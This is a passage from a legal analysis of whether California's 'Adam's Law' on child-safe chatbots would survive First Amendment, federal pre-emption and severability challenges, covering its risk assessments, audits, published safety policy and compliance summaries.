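The most useful new decision is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which a divided Ninth Circuit panel on 9 November 2026 allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that these were factual disclosures relevant to investors, and applied intermediate scrutiny. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court comparing the disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". The court also credited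 studies in which compulsory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

The panel took the opposite view of compulsory reports on climate-related financial risk, finding that they probably failed strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these reports required companies to predict an uncertain future and make value judgements about how to respond. All of these are preliminary rulings on who is likely to win, and the climate decision could still go to a larger panel or the Supreme Court.

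### The private risk assessment

The risk assessment is the most vulnerable requirement. It combines assessment with mitigation, which is close to the duty to "opine on and mitigate" that the court blocked in 2024. An opponent could also cite the ruling on climate risk, because deciding whether a chatbot could cause "severe" emotional harm to "a reasonable child" takes both prediction and judgement.

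Keeping the assessment private would not fully answer this objection. The Design Code's reports were also confidential, but the court saw no reason for that to exempt the requirement to write them from the First Amendment. The penalties in Adam's Law are also double the Design Code's maximums of $2,500 and $7,500 per child.

The state's best reply is that the Design Code required companies to judge material that children might find online, much of it written by other people, while Adam's Law requires an operator to test its own product. When the fictional Marlow checks whether its chatbot stores a child's home address, it measures a fact and takes no position on a public controversy. The 2024 opinion left room for this argument because the court accepted that a duty to measure and report certain other risks might be lawful. The court objected to making companies assess the risk that children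 would be exposed to speech the state disfavoured.

But some of Marlow's tests examine speech, such as messages that encourage a teenager to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were. If they are protected, the duty to mitigate looks more like indirect censorship.

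Facial challenges are hard to win, but the 2024 challenge to the risk reports succeeded because every covered business had to write one. Challengers to Adam's Law would have the same procedural advantage, because every operator that admits children must write a risk assessment.

California has a better case than it had in 2024, but it could still lose. It would find it easier to defend a duty to run specified tests and record the results, because the operator would not have to decide what counts as severe harm. Judges also have a practical reason to rule narrowly, because a broad ruling could endanger state privacy laws that require assessments of certain high-risk uses of data. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) counted 18 such laws.

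### The published child safety policy

A challenger could compare the child safety policy to the reports in *X Corp.*, because in both cases the state chooses the subjects and the company must address them publicly. A company that disputes the claim that its chatbot causes emotional harm might also object to having to explain how it prevents that harm.

The policy requirement is easier to defend than the risk assessment. The policy mostly describes existing features, such as age checks and session limits, and parents can use it to decide whether to let a child use the product. Operators also write it in their own words, unlike a compulsory warning label. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, argues that California's social media warnings are unconstitutional because they make platforms convey the government's subjective views. Adam's Law does not prescribe any opinion about the dangers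 of chatbots.

The policy will probably survive. If a court objected, it could strike the requirement to explain how the design prevents harm and leave the required factual descriptions in place.

### The audit

The best argument for the audit is that it checks a company's controls without demanding its opinions about content. An auditor can find out whether Marlow's filter was on after each update without asking Marlow what children should read. The auditor makes the findings, and the operator mainly has to pay for the work and hand over documents. Governments have long required companies to have their accounts audited, and few people consider that a violation of free speech.

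Opponents can answer that the auditor must also examine controls on what the chatbot says. To judge whether Marlow takes reasonable measures against "excessive praise", an auditor needs some idea of how much praise is excessive. The operator may then change the chatbot's replies to satisfy the auditor, so opponents can argue that California is making companies pay private auditors to censor them.

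That is a serious argument against barring some of the 14 behaviours, but a weaker one against requiring audits. If a court struck down the rule on flattery, an auditor would no longer need to check compliance with that rule, but the audit would still cover subjects such as age checks, the sale of personal data and the one-hour session limit.

Courts may also be more willing to uphold rules on design features than rules on words. In August 2026 a judge refused to block California's 2024 restrictions on addictive feeds, ruling that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of a minor's own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The ruling should help the state defend limits on memory and session length. It helps less with the barred behaviours, because a chatbot composes sentences, while a feed only selects which posts to show.

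The final amendments to the bill made the audit easier to defend, because they removed the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

### The two summaries

A company cannot refuse to report its own violations to the Attorney General on the ground that the summary might incriminate it, because the privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. A free-speech claim would be more promising, but neither the company nor the attesting officer has to agree with the auditor. The company only has to report what the auditor found, and the officer only has to attest that the summary is accurate.

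Secrecy makes the summary sent to the Attorney General harder for California to defend. The court upheld the emissions reports partly because investors could use them, but parents will not normally see the summary. The state would have to defend it as an ordinary aid to enforcement, like many other filings that regulators receive. That argument should be enough to defend the reporting of findings about controls. Findings about the mitigation of emotional harm would be more vulnerable to challenge because they depend on the contested risk assessment.

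The public summary is the requirement most like the emissions reports. It gives customers the results of an outside check on the company's operations, so the commercial speech test could well apply. An operator could object that it must publish criticism of itself on its own website, on a subject on which experts disagree, but the law lets the operator write the summary and keep it general.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would still have to show that the summary directly serves its purpose. The state has no studies like the emissions studies showing that vague audit summaries make children safer. A more detailed summary would intrude further on the company, but the state could more easily justify it as useful information for parents.

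### Federal pre-emption

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A president cannot pre-empt state law by executive order alone, but a federal agency can if Congress has given it the power to do so.

In December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A company could raise the same First Amendment objection to Adam's Law.

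The order contains a narrow exception for child safety. It directed the administration to draft a proposal for Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and said the proposal should not cover lawful state protections for children. The exception does not expressly restrict the task force, so the Justice Department could still sue over Adam's Law, though a suit would be hard to reconcile with proposing that Congress leave such protections in place. The White House Accord is voluntary and does not pre-empt state law.

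Congress has so far been reluctant to override the states on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The bills on children's safety introduced in the current Congress take different approaches:

| Bill, as introduced | Effect on state laws | Probable effect on Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version | Overrides only conflicting laws and lets states protect minors more | Little or none |
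| Kids Online Safety Act, House version | Overrides state laws that "relate to" its provisions | Could threaten much of the law if a court reads the phrase broadly |
| SAFE Bots Act, House | Bars states from regulating the matters it covers, including notices to minors that a chatbot is AI | Would threaten the overlapping protections; audits have a better chance because the bill does not require them |

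Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

Companies could also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that all three companies invoke it against the under-16 restrictions. The argument looks weaker for a chatbot, which writes its own replies, but the courts have not settled the question.

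Adam's Law provides that nothing in it requires an operator to break federal law, according to the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy. This clause would excuse an operator from a state requirement that conflicted with a federal one, but it could not keep the law in force if Congress barred states from regulating the subject.

### What the severability clause would save

If a court finds any provision or application of the act invalid, the severability clause keeps in force everything that can take effect without it. Because the clause covers applications as well as provisions, a court might forbid California to require evaluations of psychological harm, for example, but still let it require tests for privacy intrusion and discrimination.

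| If a court blocked only | What would remain | What would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| The risk assessment | Crisis protocol, default settings, barred behaviours and regular audits | The duty to mitigate identified risks, and the extra audit before a riskier update |
| The child safety policy | The protections it describes, and both audit summaries | The public description of those protections |
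| The audit | Risk assessments and all the child protections | Both summaries, which would have nothing to summarise |
| The public summary | The audit and the Attorney General's summary | The public's only guaranteed account of the results |

California courts give a severability clause great weight, but they still ask whether the remaining text makes sense and whether the legislature would have wanted it on its own. In *Sanchez*, the appeals court sent the climate law back to the trial judge to decide whether the valid emissions reporting requirements could remain in force without the invalid ones. In the Design Code case, the courts are still deciding which parts of the law can remain in force without a provision that gave businesses time to correct violations.

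The clause could also leave children with less protection. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors in one section and creates their replacements in another. If a court blocked the whole new chapter but applied the clause literally, the deletion would remain in force because it doesn't compel anyone to speak. Children would lose the old break reminders without gaining the new session limits. California could reply that the legislature would never have repealed the old duties without the new ones, and a court should accept that argument. The legislature could have avoided the risk by adding one sentence to restore the old duties if a court blocked the new chapter.
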